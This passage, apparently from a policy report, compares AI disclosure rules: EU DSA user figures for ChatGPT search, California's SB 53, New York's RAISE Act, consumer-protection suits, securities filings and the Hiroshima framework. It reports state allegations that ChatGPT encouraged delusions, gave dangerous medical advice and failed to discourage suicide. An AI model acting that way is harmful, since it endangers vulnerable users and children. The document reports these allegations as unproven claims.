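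The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly number of EU users at least every six months. OpenAI publishes this figure on a help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, but only for ChatGPT's search feature.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
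| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

In the 2025 index, OpenAI left the question about users of its products blank, and the figures the DSA requires it to publish do not answer that question. The index asks how many people worldwide used o3 in each product, while the DSA figure counts people in the EU who used one feature of ChatGPT, whichever model answered them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports 41.3 million users for a period that ended before OpenAI released o3. The next period includes time when o3 was available, but OpenAI gave no breakdown by model. OpenAI also warns that the latest figure is only for DSA purposes and that nobody should rely on it for anything else.

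The figures show that OpenAI can count the monthly users of a single ChatGPT feature in 27 countries, so it could not easily have blamed a lack of data for its blank answer in the index.

OpenAI's reported user numbers also led the Commission to designate ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026. A service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU can face the DSA's strictest rules. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* describes the calculation as fairly simple, since OpenAI had itself reported 159 million. But the designation came 11 months after the end of the first period in which ChatGPT search was over the limit, and the new duties don't apply until January 2027.

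From then on, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of its service, submit to independent audits and keep a public record of its advertisements. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study those risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that only some ChatGPT users use the search feature, and that it is still unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. They think OpenAI's risk assessment may have to cover chat as a "related system". If the assessment doesn't cover chat, the audits could miss the conversations about health or loneliness that worry people most.

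The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (ITdaily, *OpenAI*), and up to 1% for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to a Commission request.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

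Such a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. If this law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would probably have broken it by publishing a model card three weeks late, though it might have argued that the preview was still a test.

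SB 53 prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A catastrophe here is, roughly, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The rule would not cover a developer that left a coding assistant off a list of products, or one that exaggerated how well its program ranks patients.

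Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. METR similarly tells readers where the gaps are. The larger developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but those summaries aren't public.

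Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $300 million for misleading the EU about a model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is broadly similar to California's law and also lets the attorney general sue over false statements. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each.

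Both states use thresholds to spare small companies, but a threshold based on the number of computing operations used in training may come to exclude capable models as training methods become more efficient. Neither law requires companies to list their products or report how many users those products have.

### Deceptive claims and the suits over ChatGPT

Consumer-protection law is much older. The Federal Trade Commission Act and similar state laws generally let companies choose what to say about their products but prohibit misleading claims, including half-truths that leave out something important.

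In September 2024, for example, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which investigators thought was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain to customers how it calculated such figures. The state could act without proving anything about catastrophic risk because the company had made a specific claim about a product that hospitals were using.

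The largest test so far began on October 14, 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press that month, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

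These suits concern ChatGPT as a product rather than the model alone. A child's experience of ChatGPT depends on the age rules, filters, memory and system prompt as well as the model, and OpenAI's assurances covered the whole product. Another company could use the same model through the API without having promised parents anything. OpenAI can't answer the suits just by pointing to good test results for the model, since a model that performs well in tests may still be part of a product that doesn't check ages properly. The states don't necessarily have to work out which part failed if they can show that ChatGPT as a whole didn't match what OpenAI told the public.

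A lawsuit can also bring out facts that no disclosure rule requires a company to publish. Each side can normally demand relevant internal documents from the other, which here might show what OpenAI knew about its younger users. Some of these documents may become public at a trial, although companies often settle first or persuade the court to seal them.

Deception law is a poor way to get companies to disclose information, because it generally punishes misleading claims, not silence. OpenAI took no obvious legal risk by leaving the index's question about users blank, but a badly wrong figure might have given a customer or a state grounds to sue. A careful lawyer would therefore often advise a company to say less.

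### Statements to investors

Securities law addresses that weakness by requiring companies to disclose information and making them liable for errors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public usually files a registration statement, called an S-1, describing its business and risks. Once the statement takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue if it contained a false statement about something important, or left out something needed to keep it from misleading them. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake.

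In an amended S-1 filed on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. In its public risk report in August, it had said only that research was not yet going twice as fast. The risk of being sued may have made Anthropic more forthcoming, but METR's criticism of the August report, published five days before the filing, could explain the change equally well.

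That statement is about research, but the same liability covers any statement in the filing about Claude.ai or Claude Code. That liability gives Anthropic a strong reason to check claims about revenue or customers before making them. Public companies also have to report when a single customer accounts for 10% or more of their revenue, which is more than most developers disclosed to the index about their customers.

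However, the test for disclosure is whether information matters to investors, not patients. If Ward brought in a tiny share of Fennick's revenue, Fennick could probably leave it out of its filing, unless Ward was so dangerous that lawsuits could threaten the whole company. Companies that never sell shares to the public don't have to file an S-1.

### The Hiroshima framework

The G7 countries' code of conduct for AI, which Google agreed to in 2023, has a voluntary reporting system called the Hiroshima framework. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the system and publishes companies' answers to a standard set of questions.

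OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) dates from April 2025, the month before the index team began collecting companies' reports. OpenAI describes how it classifies risks, tests models and protects personal data. Some answers are specific. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. Other answers are hard to check, such as the statement that test findings "often lead to" further safeguards.

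The questions on risk and security cover a company's processes, so it can answer them well without naming its largest products or saying how many users they have. A company that takes part gets some credit for openness, and one that declines or answers vaguely faces no penalty. A false answer might still count as deceptive if customers relied on it, but such a case would be much harder to bring than one about an advertisement.

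### Should more disclosure be compulsory?

The compulsory rules still don't require developers to answer most of the index's product questions. In 2024, the index's makers compared their 100 indicators with six laws and voluntary codes, some still in draft, and found that each covered between 5 and 30 indicators (Bernard, 2024, *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*). The laws have changed since, but none of those in force requires a developer to publish a list of the products that run on its model along with the number of people who use each.

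One reason to require companies to publish user figures is competition. A company that publishes them when others don't informs its rivals and learns nothing in return, whereas under a common rule all companies disclose the same information and can see each other's. A rule can also set definitions, so that one company doesn't count subscribers while another counts queries. And it prevents companies from staying silent to avoid the risk, under deception law, of giving a wrong answer.

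Experience with the DSA suggests that such a rule can work. OpenAI has published an EU user figure for ChatGPT search several times, and this has not obviously done its business serious harm, since the figure has more than quadrupled in 18 months. But that is a single figure for a very popular product, and companies might reasonably object more to a breakdown that showed which of their products were failing.

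The usual objection to mandatory disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. This is a strong reason not to publish the names of customers, who may want privacy, or technical details that a rival could copy, but a weaker one for withholding the names of a company's own products, which it advertises anyway. The EU's documentation form already has companies give exact figures to the AI Office and ranges to others. A rule on products could work the same way. Companies would publish a range, such as 1 to 10 million users, and file the exact number confidentially, though the public would have to trust the office to read the file.

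Security is a good reason to withhold the details of a filter or the results of tests on biological weapons, which attackers could use, but a poor reason to hide which model a translation app runs on. A public list of the products built on a model is one of the harder cases, because if a flaw turned up in the model, the list would help hospitals protect themselves but also help hackers find those hospitals. For a few sensitive products, it might be better to tell the regulator and the customers and keep the public list vague.

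Cost is a bigger worry for small companies than for OpenAI. A tutoring start-up with three employees can probably name the model it uses easily, but counting users by product and model, keeping records and paying a lawyer to check it all would be a burden. A size threshold like the DSA's 45 million users would help, but it would exempt Ward again. A small company with a dangerous product should probably have to disclose more than a large company with a harmless one, which is roughly how the AI Act's high-risk rules work.

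Mandatory disclosure can also become box-ticking. The documentation form recommends 20 words on a model's architecture and 100 on its design, and a developer could fill in both without disclosing much. In its DSA letter, OpenAI explains that a median response time of "0 hours" means between 1 and 30 minutes, but doesn't say which model answered a question. A fixed form also goes out of date quickly. The only user figure the law has compelled OpenAI to disclose for ChatGPT is for search, because search engines existed when legislators wrote the DSA and chatbots of this kind barely did.

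Better forms would help a little, but companies are more likely to take a form seriously if they expect someone to read their answers and ask about gaps. Bernard notes that outsiders could rarely verify social media companies' transparency reports, and expected the same for AI unless laws required audits or independent access. The EU has now given its officials that access for many products, but a unit of 36 people can't check every answer, so a wider mandate would need more inspectors as well as more questions.
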